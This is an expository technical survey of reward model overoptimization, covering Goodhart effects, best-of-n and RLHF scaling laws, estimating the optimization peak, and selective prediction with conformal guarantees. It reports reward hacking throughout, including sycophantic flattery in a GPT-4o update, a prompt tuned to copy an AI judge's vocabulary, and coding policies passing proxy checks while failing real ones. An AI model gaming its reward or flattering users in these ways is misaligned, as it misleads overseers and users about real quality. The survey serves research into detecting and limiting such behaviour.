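# Finding the Limits of a Trained Model's Reliable Behavior Before Optimization Crosses Them

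## What reliability means for a trained model, and why optimization leaves the reliable region

Developers train a machine-learning model by adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs fit a set of examples, then use it on new inputs. A well-trained model is usually right on inputs that resemble the examples. On less similar inputs, it may still be right, or it may be wrong in ways nobody has checked. This matters most when an optimizer, meaning any process that searches for high-scoring results, relies on the model to score them. The search moves toward high scores, and the best scores often lie where there were few examples. Researchers have proposed several ways to find the limits of reliable behavior before a search crosses them, but they disagree about which ones work.

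A model's reliable region is the set of inputs and outputs on which its errors stay below a stated level, and the boundary is the edge of that region. What counts as an error depends on what the model does.

A reward model takes a prompt and a candidate output and returns a number that rates how good the output is. Developers train it on preferences, which they collect by having people or another model compare two outputs and pick the better one. Its reliable region consists of the prompt–output pairs for which its score is close to the value the designers would assign. Often, though, only the order of the scores matters. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives the example of a scorer that adds the same constant to every true value. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is correct, so choosing the top-scoring output still selects the best one.

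Other models, such as chatbots and robot controllers, answer questions or take actions. Their reliable region is the set of questions or states in which the model responds acceptably at least, say, 99 times in 100. This threshold is a choice, and the region that allows one failure in 100 lies inside the region that allows one in ten. A claim that a model is reliable up to some boundary therefore means little unless it states the threshold.

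### Failures of competence and failures of intended behavior

A model shows a failure of competence when it can't do the task, as when a chatbot gets a long multiplication wrong. An ordinary test on fresh examples of the same task will usually reveal this. The same test can miss a failure of intended behavior, in which the model is able to do the task but does something other than what its designers wanted.

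Lambert's *Over Optimization*, a chapter of an online textbook, makes a closely related distinction between overfitting and over-optimization. A model that overfits has memorized its training examples, so its accuracy on new examples of the same task gets worse. Over-optimization does improve the model at what its training measures, but that measure doesn't fully match the goal. Lambert's examples are long, confident answers that score well without being helpful, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise a reward model's score.

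The April 2025 update of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users and endorsed implausible claims. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update's changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check, and user feedback, which sometimes favors agreeable answers, probably made the problem worse. OpenAI's offline evaluations and its trials with a small number of users had generally looked good, and nothing suggests that the model had become less capable.

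One kind of failure can cause the other. When a reward model misjudges some type of answer, that is a failure of competence. Training a chatbot against that reward model turns the mistake into unintended behavior in the chatbot.

### Proxies, policies and optimization pressure

Designers rarely have a formula for what they want (the true objective), so they optimize an imperfect measure of it (the proxy). Reward models are the most studied proxies, but automatic checks are proxies too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) points out that rewards for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps, and that unit tests cover only part of what code should do. In experiments, researchers need a stand-in for the true objective that they can easily consult. Some use problems whose answers can be checked, and others use a separate "gold" reward model in place of human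 judges.

The policy is the model whose outputs the optimizer is meant to improve, and the base policy is that model before optimization. The simplest method is best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy, scores them with the proxy, and keeps the highest-scoring one, without changing the model's weights. Reinforcement learning changes the weights by repeatedly generating outputs from the policy, scoring them with the proxy, and training the policy to make high-scoring outputs more likely. When the proxy is a reward model trained on human preferences, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can also optimize the prompt. Wahi reports a production system in which a revised prompt raised an AI judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The revised prompt had copied the judge's favored vocabulary, and the system's precision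 at finding defects did not change.

Reward hacking is behavior that earns proxy reward by exploiting the proxy's errors instead of doing the task. Overoptimization is the broader regime in which higher proxy scores go with lower values on the true objective.

Optimization pressure is how strongly selection or training pushes for a high proxy score. Researchers usually track its effect by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the optimized policy and the base policy. This is the average, over outputs sampled from the optimized policy, of the natural logarithm of each output's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the base policy. It is measured in nats. At zero nats, the two policies are the same. At one nat, the optimized policy's outputs are on (geometric) average 2.7 times as likely as they were under the base policy. In RLHF, developers often subtract a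 multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to penalize movement away from the base policy.

KL divergence is a good measure of optimization within a single method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar amount of optimization. They also note that a policy can drift in directions unrelated to the reward, while a small, targeted change can alter behavior a great deal.

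### Why average accuracy does not settle the matter

The standard test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs, which is how often it gives the higher score to the output that people preferred. This accuracy is an average over a fixed collection of outputs, but optimization produces outputs outside that collection.

In RLHF, the reward model learns from outputs of the starting policy, then scores a policy that moves further from that starting point with every update. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a case of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it is later used on. Reward model benchmarks have the same weakness because their outputs come from other models. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy on these benchmarks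 may mislead when the policy's own outputs are substantially different.

Choosing among candidates can cause trouble even when the candidates themselves don't shift, because the highest-scoring output is more likely than a typical one to be overrated by the scorer. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) identifies this effect with the winner's curse, the tendency of the winning bidder at an auction to have overestimated the prize. Suppose one output in a thousand is worthless but contains a trick that earns the top score. In a random sample, about 0.1% of outputs would contain the trick, too few to show up in an accuracy figure. Best-of-1,000 sampling has a 63% chance of drawing at least one such output, and whenever it does, it returns one. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports the same effect in models that control robots, where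 the top-scoring movement is more and more often an overestimated one as n grows.

Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) formalize this in *Whether or Where?*. They rank all of a policy's possible outputs to a prompt by proxy score and give each a position u from 0 (lowest) to 1 (highest). The position of the output that best-of-n selects then has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which is concentrated near 1 when n is large. At n = 64, about half of the selected outputs come from the top one percent by score. A drop in true value within that one percent can therefore ruin the best-of-n result while barely changing the average over all outputs.

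The evidence on whether a reward model's accuracy predicts the results of optimizing against it is mixed, and depends on the optimization method. Shang and colleagues trained four language models by reinforcement learning against 13 reward models and compared the reward models' ranking accuracy with the gains on a gold reward. Versions of accuracy that ignore mistakes likely to be harmless usually predicted the gains better than the standard version. Even so, the correlation stayed below 0.4, and it was negative in some settings. The benchmark in *RewardBench 2* (2025) strongly predicts how well a reward model does in best-of-n sampling, but for RLHF it also matters whether the policy and the reward model come from the same model family.

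Gui and colleagues found few real failures in the top percentile, the subject of their theory. They examined 65 combinations of reward model and task, with 32 answers per prompt. Wrong answers were over-represented in the top eighth of scores in six combinations, all of which involved writing code. Plain ranking accuracy predicted where a limit on n would help about as well as their tail measure did, with an AUROC of 0.97 against 0.98. AUROC is the chance that a measure ranks a random case where the limit helps above a random case where it doesn't, and guessing gives 0.5.

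So average accuracy is a decent guide to how a model behaves under mild selection among a policy's ordinary outputs, but a poor one after long training. A model that shows no failures at n = 32 may still fail at n = 10,000.

### A worked example with Gaussian noise

In the simplest case, which can be worked out by hand, the true value of a policy's outputs follows a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the proxy equals the true value plus independent standard normal noise. On random outputs, the proxy's average error is zero, and it ranks three out of four pairs correctly.

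Now take the best of 1,000. Proxy scores have variance 1 + 1 = 2, so their standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, which puts the winner's proxy score at about 4.6. To find what the winner is worth, use the formula that Gao and colleagues give for this model, in which the expected true value is the score times the true value's share of the total variance:

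E[true value | score s] = s · 1/(1 + 1) = s/2

The winner is worth about 2.3. The other 2.3 is luck.

Best-of-n has a convenient formula for the distance it travels. A single draw lands uniformly on the scale of positions u, the winner has density n·uⁿ⁻¹ on the same scale, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over winners gives

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 1,000 this is 6.9 − 1.0, or about 5.9 nats.

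| n | KL (nats) | Winner's proxy score | Winner's true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 5.4 | 2.7 |

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the formula as an equality under its assumptions, but *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that in general it is only an upper bound. The counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. However large n gets, the best-of-n policy can at most give the good output every time, which puts it log 2, or 0.69 nats, from the original model, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the n draws are unlikely to contain the same output twice, as with long texts. It also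 doesn't depend on the quality of the proxy, so it gives 5.9 nats for best-of-1,000 whether the proxy is perfect or useless.

The last column of the table never falls as n grows. Noise of this sort halves the gain at every n, and a designer who knows this can halve every score and still pick the same winner. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold score rose and then fell, so they concluded that something other than well-behaved independent noise had to be causing the fall.

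One possible cause is heavy-tailed error, whose extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve or an exponential distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that whether too much optimization is merely useless or harmful depends on the tail of the error. But bell-shaped error can also do harm if it is wider for bad outputs than for good ones, because the very highest scores then come mostly from bad outputs that the proxy overrated by chance. Gui and colleagues show that under these conditions best-of-n can do worse than picking at random. In one of their simulated failures, the proxy still had a ranking accuracy of 0.83.

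Where an error occurs therefore matters more than how large it is. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified policy with a single prompt, that a wrong score usually does no harm if it is below the policy's current average score, because training does not move the policy toward such outputs. Some errors even help, since scoring a mediocre answer too low can keep training from settling on it when a better but rarer answer exists. They also show that errors on very improbable outputs hardly matter. This is consistent with the one-in-a-thousand trick above because their guarantee covers a fixed length of training, and the longer the training, the rarer the output must be. Similarly, in best-of-n, an output with probability p starts to matter when n approaches 1/p.

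### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

The general name for this is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart. In its popular form, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) divides it into four effects.

- Regressional: choosing for a high proxy score also chooses for the noise that separates the proxy from the goal, as in the Gaussian example.
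- Extremal: selection pushes into a region where the relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds, as when a reward model has learned that longer answers are better and goes on rewarding length long after it has stopped helping.
- Causal: proxy and goal go together without the proxy producing the goal, so that raising the proxy directly does nothing for the goal; informative answers tend to be long, but padding an answer does not make it informative.
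- Adversarial: another agent with goals of its own exploits the measure, like the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Optimization leaves the reliable region mainly through the extremal effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the regressional effect to interpolation and the extremal effect to extrapolation, and judges the extremal effect harder to anticipate because behavior changes sharply. Gao and colleagues attributed the decline in their gold scores mainly to the extremal effect. They did not expect any adversarial effect because the models of 2022 were too weak to produce one, and they warned that their curves might stop holding once models were strong enough.

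### Six answers and three disputes

Some researchers try to find the limit in advance by optimizing against a proxy under controlled conditions and recording where the true objective peaks. Others want the model to decline cases it is likely to get wrong. In this approach, called selective prediction, the model answers only when a confidence score passes a threshold, and its users track the share of cases answered (coverage) and the error rate among those answers (selective risk). Selective prediction works best when the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

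A third answer is to keep searching but penalize outputs whose predicted scores are uncertain. This method, called pessimism, scores each output by a low estimate of its value, usually the predicted score minus a multiple of the uncertainty. The relevant uncertainty is epistemic, meaning that more data would reduce it, and it is commonly estimated from the disagreement within an ensemble of models trained for the same task. A fourth answer is to limit optimization without locating the boundary, for instance with a KL budget, which caps how far the policy may move. The remaining two answers use new evidence. One is to search deliberately for inputs that make the model fail, and the other is to re-measure the boundary repeatedly during optimization.

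Their advocates disagree on three questions. The first is whether uncertainty rises where an optimizer finds errors. Pessimism requires this, but it may not happen, since a model can be confidently wrong far from its data. The second is whether the boundary can be detected from inside the model, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to detect some property in the model's internal activations. The third is whether a warning signal that developers make part of training still works once the model has learned to score well against it.

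## The view that the limit can be charted in advance

The most direct way to find where reliability ends is to optimize past that point on purpose, in a harmless setting, and record what happens. Researchers who favor this approach argue that as optimization pressure grows, the score on the true objective rises, levels off and falls along a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers. If they are right, a developer could measure the start of the curve, fit the two numbers, and calculate where the peak lies before a real training run reaches it.

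### The original curves

Fitting such curves takes more human preference labels than most researchers can afford. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the human judges with a gold reward model of 6 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). A policy with 1.2 billion parameters answered prompts, and in each pair of answers, the one with the higher gold score counted as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized against each proxy, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

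They plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so its square root behaves like an ordinary distance. With the base policy's gold score set to zero, two formulas fit the data:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here R is the gold score, α reflects how fast optimization improves it at first, and β reflects how fast that benefit shrinks. Both numbers depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues interpret β mostly as the extremal Goodhart effect, and α as the proxy's apparent gain minus the part due to ordinary noise. The reinforcement learning formula cannot be right very close to the base policy, because its slope at d = 0 is infinite. The researchers tried versions without this flaw, but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra adjustable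 number.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" provides the best evidence that the limit can be charted in advance. Its best-of-n formula was chosen using data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats of KL divergence, and still fit when the experiment was extended to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats.

The coefficients were regular too. As the proxies got larger, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α served for every proxy size, and only β changed. This makes it possible to predict the peak for a proxy of one size from experiments on others. The size of the policy mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter policy started higher and gained less than the 1.2-billion-parameter one, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. (These were the only two policy sizes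 in the experiment.)

Other relationships were less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. More data helped above that point, but α and β showed no clear trend as it increased. Gao and colleagues also found no satisfactory formula for the proxy's own score, the one number a developer can always see.

Most of their reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. When they added one, the policy reached a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence, but its gold score still depended only on the divergence. The penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve, much as ending training early would have. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings.

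### Calculating the peak

A curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope of αd − βd² is α − 2βd, which gives

d = α/(2β), or a KL divergence of α²/(4β²)

and a gold score of α²/(4β) at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the slope of αd − βd log d is α − β log d − β, which gives

d = exp(α/β − 1)

and a gold score of βd.

For an invented proxy with α = 1 and β = 0.2 under best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = 2.5, which is a KL divergence of 6.25 nats. Setting log n − (n − 1)/n equal to 6.25 gives n of about 1,400. The gold score is 0.90 at n = 10, 1.18 at n = 100 and 1.25 at the peak, then falls to 1.16 by n = 60,000. A developer who drew 60,000 samples would use about 43 times as many as the peak requires and get a gold score 7% lower.

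Small errors in the fit shift this peak a long way but barely reduce the gold score. If the developer's estimate of β is 10% too low, the calculated peak moves to n = 6,100, and if it is 10% too high, to about 480. Either choice still achieves about 99% of the best possible gold score because the curve is nearly flat at the top. In reinforcement learning, the peak's location is more sensitive to such errors because the ratio α/β appears in an exponent. Raising the ratio by 10%, from 3 to 3.3, raises the KL divergence at the peak by 82%.

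### The same hump without a reward model

Some training methods skip the reward model and adjust the policy directly, raising the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the rejected one. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in performance with these methods, even though there is no separate proxy to exploit. They trained language models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods (IPO and SLiC) with seven strengths of KL constraint. In place of a gold score, they used how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. When the constraint was loose, performance often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the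 data. The smallest model declined almost immediately, while the largest showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

Their explanation is that preference pairs barely constrain the policy on answers that nobody compared. In their simplest example, the data contain one vote for A over B and one for B over A. Any policy that gives A and B equal probability fits these votes as well as possible, even one that nearly always outputs a third answer, C.

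The reinforcement learning formula fit Gao and colleagues' curves well, with half the typical error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which is the best-of-n formula, fit about as well. Beyond the peak, this quadratic falls much faster than the reinforcement learning formula, so the data support a rise and fall but don't establish how steep the fall is. For models of a given size, neither the training loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs tracked the quality of the summaries, so these ordinary training statistics didn't help locate the peak.

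### How much optimization a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues had left open how the limit depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose a rule: the best achievable gain in gold reward grows as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL budget in nats.

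The derivation uses a simplified model with a large pool of possible responses, whose gold rewards are drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. For any prompt, a fraction p of the pool is relevant. The proof gives two separate upper bounds on the gain.

The budget sets one ceiling on the gain in reward, no matter how good the preference data are. A policy that knows nothing about the rewards earns the average reward. For a policy within K nats of it, a standard inequality limits the gain over that average to K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. Minimizing this over t gives a ceiling of σ√(2K).

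The other bound comes from the data. M comparisons can mention at most 2M responses, and on average only 2pM of these are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other responses, so the policy can at best pick the winner among those 2pM. The best of that many draws from a bell curve beats the average by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

Budget beyond the point where the two ceilings meet is wasted, so Aouad and colleagues recommend a K of about log(pM). Because of the logarithm, one more nat requires about 2.7 (e) times as many comparisons, and five more require 148 times as many. The return also shrinks, since going from 5 nats to 6 raises the ceiling by only 10%.

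Even the factor of 2.7 is optimistic. To show that gains of this order are achievable, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair within a set of √(2M) responses, which gives a useful budget of about log(p√(2M)). Each extra nat then requires e², or 7.4, times as many comparisons. The fraction p is also unknown for real datasets. With 300,000 comparisons, log(pM) is 12.6 nats if every response is relevant to every prompt and 8.0 nats if one in a hundred is. The rule is therefore more useful for scaling up a budget that already works than for choosing the first one.

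Aouad and colleagues used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to label 300 comparisons between responses to each of 1,000 prompts. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts, with up to 8,192 responses each, and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached at any n.

For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. √(log M) and log M are almost impossible to tell apart here, since log M only runs from 6.4 to 12.6 and a square root is nearly straight over that range. When the researchers added noise that changed about a third of the labels, log M fit slightly better for the smallest proxy. With clean labels and larger proxies, √(log M) fit better by a statistically significant margin. Under either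 formula, the peak rises very slowly with more data, which is what a developer most needs to know. The close fit is surprising because the theory assumes bell-shaped gold rewards, and the rewards on the four prompts that the researchers inspected were not bell-shaped.

But the fits test the peak's height, so the estimate of what each extra nat requires, which concerns the peak's location, still rests on the theory. Under the theory's ceiling, more pressure stops helping past K = log(pM), but nothing in the proof makes the gold reward fall. Aouad and colleagues leave human preferences and actual policy training to future work.

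### Drawing the curve from the base policy's outputs

Best-of-n selects only among outputs of the base policy, so a developer who has a large batch of those outputs, each with a proxy score and a gold score, can work out the result for many values of n without running each one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* turns this into an algorithm, HedgeTune, which finds the n at which the expected true reward stops rising. The paper also includes a theorem that as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once, so a developer who finds a peak knows that no higher one lies beyond it.

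The theorem extends this guarantee to any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose that outputs between the 90th and 99th percentiles of proxy score are good, that the top 0.01% are good too, and that everything else is worthless. Best-of-25 then returns a good output 71% of the time, best-of-1,000 only 10% of the time, and best-of-100,000 nearly always. The guarantee holds if the average true value changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This condition may be common, but a developer has to check it.

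Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, extend the idea from best-of-n to training with a KL penalty. The policy that maximizes average reward minus λ times the KL divergence has a known form. Take each output's probability under the base policy, multiply it by exp(r/λ), where r is the output's reward, and rescale the results to sum to one. A small λ means strong optimization pressure. If r is the reward the policy optimizes and r′ is the reward that judges the result, then

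gain in r′ = Cov( r′ , exp(r/λ) / E[exp(r/λ)] )

with both the covariance and the average E taken over outputs of the base policy. The fraction is the factor by which optimization changes an output's probability. The gain is large when the outputs that become more likely are also the ones with high r′. With the proxy as r and the gold reward as r′, the formula draws the whole overoptimization curve before any training.

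For example, suppose the base policy has three equally likely outputs, with proxy scores of 0, 1 and 2 and gold scores of 0, 10 and 6. Its average gold score is 5.3. Reweighting with λ = 2 raises the average to 6.1, and λ = 1 raises it to 6.4. At λ = 0.25, nearly all the probability is on the third output, and the average falls back to 6.1.

The same paper explains where the square root in the earlier laws comes from. When the policy optimizes and is judged by the same reward, the gain equals λ times the sum of two KL divergences, from the base policy to the optimized one and back. For bell-shaped rewards this simplifies to σ√(2·KL), the same expression as Aouad and colleagues' budget ceiling. For other rewards it need not, so the square root is a special case, and the covariance is the safer thing to calculate. (Monteiro Paes and colleagues also use it to prove that averaging many reward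 models removes only the errors they do not share.)

The method works less well under strong optimization pressure. In tests on summarization and on safe responses to harmful prompts, the estimated gain usually settled with fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt, but it settled more slowly when λ was small. Nearly all the weight then falls on a few top-scoring samples, so the estimate depends on which ones were drawn. The estimated KL divergence also can never exceed the logarithm of the batch size, or 9.2 nats for 10,000 samples, because reweighting a batch can at most put all the weight on one sample.

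A proxy's errors have more effect as optimization pressure rises. Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that an error multiplies an output's weight by exp(error/λ), where a smaller λ means more pressure. Overrating an output by one point multiplies its weight by 2.7 at λ = 1 and by 22,000 at λ = 0.1. So an output too rare to appear in the batch could overturn the forecast.

The formula also describes an ideal optimizer, and real ones fall short of it. Best-of-n came close to the calculated optimum, but DPO and two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well below it at every KL divergence tested. These tests all used the same reward for optimizing and for judging, so the paper did not test its theorem for predicting a gold curve from proxy and gold scores.

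### Real use rarely offers a gold score

Every method so far needs gold scores. In a laboratory, a large reward model can supply them, but in real use the true objective is what people want. Gao and colleagues give two reasons for caution about this substitution. Reward models tend to make correlated errors, so a gold model may miss some of the proxy's mistakes. The labels can also differ from what people intend, as when raters reward an answer that only looks right. A curve drawn with a gold model does not show this kind of overoptimization.

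Defenders of charting can reply that HedgeTune needs the gold score only for a single calibration. The paper suggests getting it from a stronger reward model or a language model acting as judge, either of which might be too slow to use on every output. But estimating the curve from 1,000 outputs for each of 100 prompts still takes 100,000 gold scores, as many labels as Gao and colleagues generated synthetically because human ones cost too much.

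Gold scores are easy to obtain for tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems with known solutions. But developers can often optimize the gold measure directly on these tasks, so they have less need for a proxy. Charting is most useful when a trustworthy measure exists but is impractical to apply at every training step.

### A separate chart for each way of training

Reinforcement learning uses much more KL divergence than best-of-n, so a chart made with one method does not apply to the other. For example, a best-of-n peak at 6 nats is a poor guide to where a reinforcement learning run will peak. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the two methods looked more alike when pressure was measured by proxy score, although reinforcement learning reached a higher gold score. However, they could not predict the proxy score well.

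Changing the settings of a single method can also move the limit. *SimHack* (2026) studies how to forecast, before training begins, the step at which half of a policy's sampled outputs will exploit the reward. With the same starting policy, that step varied widely with the learning rate, the number of sampled outputs and the order of the training data. A policy that exploited the reward more at the start did not necessarily reach the halfway mark sooner. A useful forecast therefore has to account for the whole training setup.

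The type of flaw in the reward also affects when hacking begins. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments that planted biases in a reward and reproduced six kinds of hacking. Onset times differed substantially between biases. Onset was also gradual, so the paper reports an interval of steps for each run as well as a single reference step.

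The decline can be much steeper than the early curves suggest. In a coding experiment in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), the share of solutions that passed the proxy's checks rose to 86%, while the share that passed the gold checks peaked at 49% near step 100 of training and then fell to 12%. A small overshoot does little harm only if the curve is flat near its peak, as it was in the invented best-of-n case, where a large overshoot led to a 7% loss. That case would have been a poor guide to the coding run.

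### What an average curve leaves out

Gao and colleagues' curves are averages over many prompts, and individual prompts need not follow them. Their appendix lists the winning answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the winner was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. From n = 100 to n = 1,000 it was a sentence about a tornado, with a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was a sentence about potholes, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than that of the correct answer. The gold score rose, fell and rose again as n increased.

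Performance can also fall on whole groups of tasks while the overall average improves. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering*, the robot-control paper cited earlier, reports an experiment in which a simulated robot chose among n candidate movements using a deliberately flawed scorer. Across all 60 test cases and three kinds of flaw, the share of attempts that finished the task without breaking a safety rule rose from 43.8% at n = 1 to 47.0% at n = 75. Under one of the flaws, the share for the hardest tasks involving people fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75. Under another, the share for handing over a soda fell from 50% at n = 5 to 10% at n = 75.

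The researchers chose these examples because they showed the effect strongly, and the soda result is a drop from five successes to one, with ten attempts at each n. Still, a developer who looked only at the overall figures for n = 1 and n = 75 would have preferred n = 75 and unknowingly accepted more failures around people. Separate curves for each kind of task would reveal such reversals, but they would require gold scores for every kind. Each curve would still show an average, and a deployed model would keep receiving prompts that none of the curves cover.

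## The view that the model should decline the cases it is likely to get wrong

An overoptimization curve gives one limit for a whole policy, while selective prediction sets the limit case by case. Any case the model declines can go to a person or a stronger model. The method requires a score that tends to be lower when the model is wrong, and enough labeled examples to choose the score below which the model should decline. It doesn't require knowing why the model fails.

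### From the reject rule to the risk–coverage curve

C. K. Chow analyzed the basic rule for when to decline in a 1970 paper on errors and rejections in pattern recognition. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0 for a right answer, and d for declining. If the model is right with probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the model should answer only when 1 − p is at most d. If the penalty for declining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

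Chow's rule needs accurate probabilities and a penalty for declining. The penalty is often hard to set, as when a self-driving car hands control back to its driver. In 2010, Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener instead studied the problem as a trade-off between how many cases the model answers and how often those answers are wrong. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied this approach to deep learning.

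Their selective classifier has two parts. A predictor f produces an answer for each case x, and a selector g decides whether to give it (g = 1) or decline (g = 0). The selector compares a confidence score with a threshold. Then

coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[loss · g(x)] / E[g(x)]

where E is the average over all cases, and the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one.

Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, answers 600, and gets 48 of those wrong. Its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 48/600, or 8%. If it would have made 200 errors by answering every question, declining avoided 152 errors but also withheld 248 correct answers.

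Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold moves gives a risk–coverage curve. In the example, the curve ends at 20% risk when the model answers everything. A useless confidence score would leave the curve flat at 20%, while a perfect one would keep the risk at zero up to 80% coverage. The area under the curve (AURC) averages the risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. A more accurate model can have a lower AURC even if its confidence score is no better at spotting errors.

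Only the order of the scores matters, so a score can work well without being a calibrated probability. Geifman and El-Yaniv used the network's largest output probability as the score. On ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, this gave about 10% error at 60% coverage. Another score, which measures how much the output varies when parts of the network are randomly switched off, gave more than 20%.

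### Setting the threshold with a guarantee

A developer chooses the threshold on a calibration set of labeled cases that were not used in training. The error rate observed there may be low by luck, so it can't be taken as the true rate. If the true error rate were 10.1%, a sample of 600 answers would still contain 48 or fewer errors about 5% of the time. The developer in the example can therefore be 95% confident only that the selective risk is below about 10.1%, so the threshold narrowly fails to meet a 10% budget.

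This calculation holds for one threshold fixed in advance, and trying several gives luck more chances. Geifman and El-Yaniv search for the threshold by repeatedly halving the range, and divide the allowed probability of failure by the number of steps. On ImageNet, they could guarantee an error rate of 2% with 99.9% confidence while answering almost 60% of cases. (This counts an answer as right if the correct label is among the network's top five.)

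Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), gives a different kind of guarantee. Let λ be how strict the system is, R(λ) its average loss on n calibration cases, B the largest possible loss and α the target. The method picks the smallest λ for which

(n/(n + 1)) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α

In effect, it adds one imaginary case with the worst possible loss and chooses the most permissive setting that still meets the target, α. The expected loss on the next case is then at most α for any model.

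The proof starts with a hypothetical setting, the most permissive one that keeps the average loss over all n + 1 real cases, including the next one, at or below α. The next case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss under this setting is at most α. The actual method can't see the next case and assumes it has the maximum loss, so its setting is at least as strict, and a stricter setting never increases the loss.

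The last step restricts which losses the method can handle. Suppose a wrong answer counts as 1, and a right answer or a refusal as 0. A stricter threshold never increases this loss, so the guarantee applies. But it bounds wrong answers per question asked, not per question answered. In the example, the formula gives (48 + 1)/1,001, or 4.9%, so the threshold meets a 5% target even though 8% of the answers are wrong. A model that answered only 60 questions and got 48 wrong would also meet the target.

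Selective risk doesn't satisfy the condition, because a stricter threshold may remove mostly right answers and leave a higher share of wrong ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for losses that can rise as the threshold gets stricter, their formula may allow an expected loss arbitrarily close to the maximum. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, repair the method by starting from the strictest setting and loosening it only as long as every setting along the way meets the target. Their guarantee has an extra term that grows with how much the chosen setting depends on any single calibration case. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) relies on a similar stability.

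The two guarantees also differ in how they handle an unlucky draw of the calibration set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the conformal expectation averages over the draw of both the calibration set and the next case, so a particular calibration set can produce a threshold that is too permissive. Geifman and El-Yaniv's bound limits the probability of this. Neither guarantee applies to a particular question.

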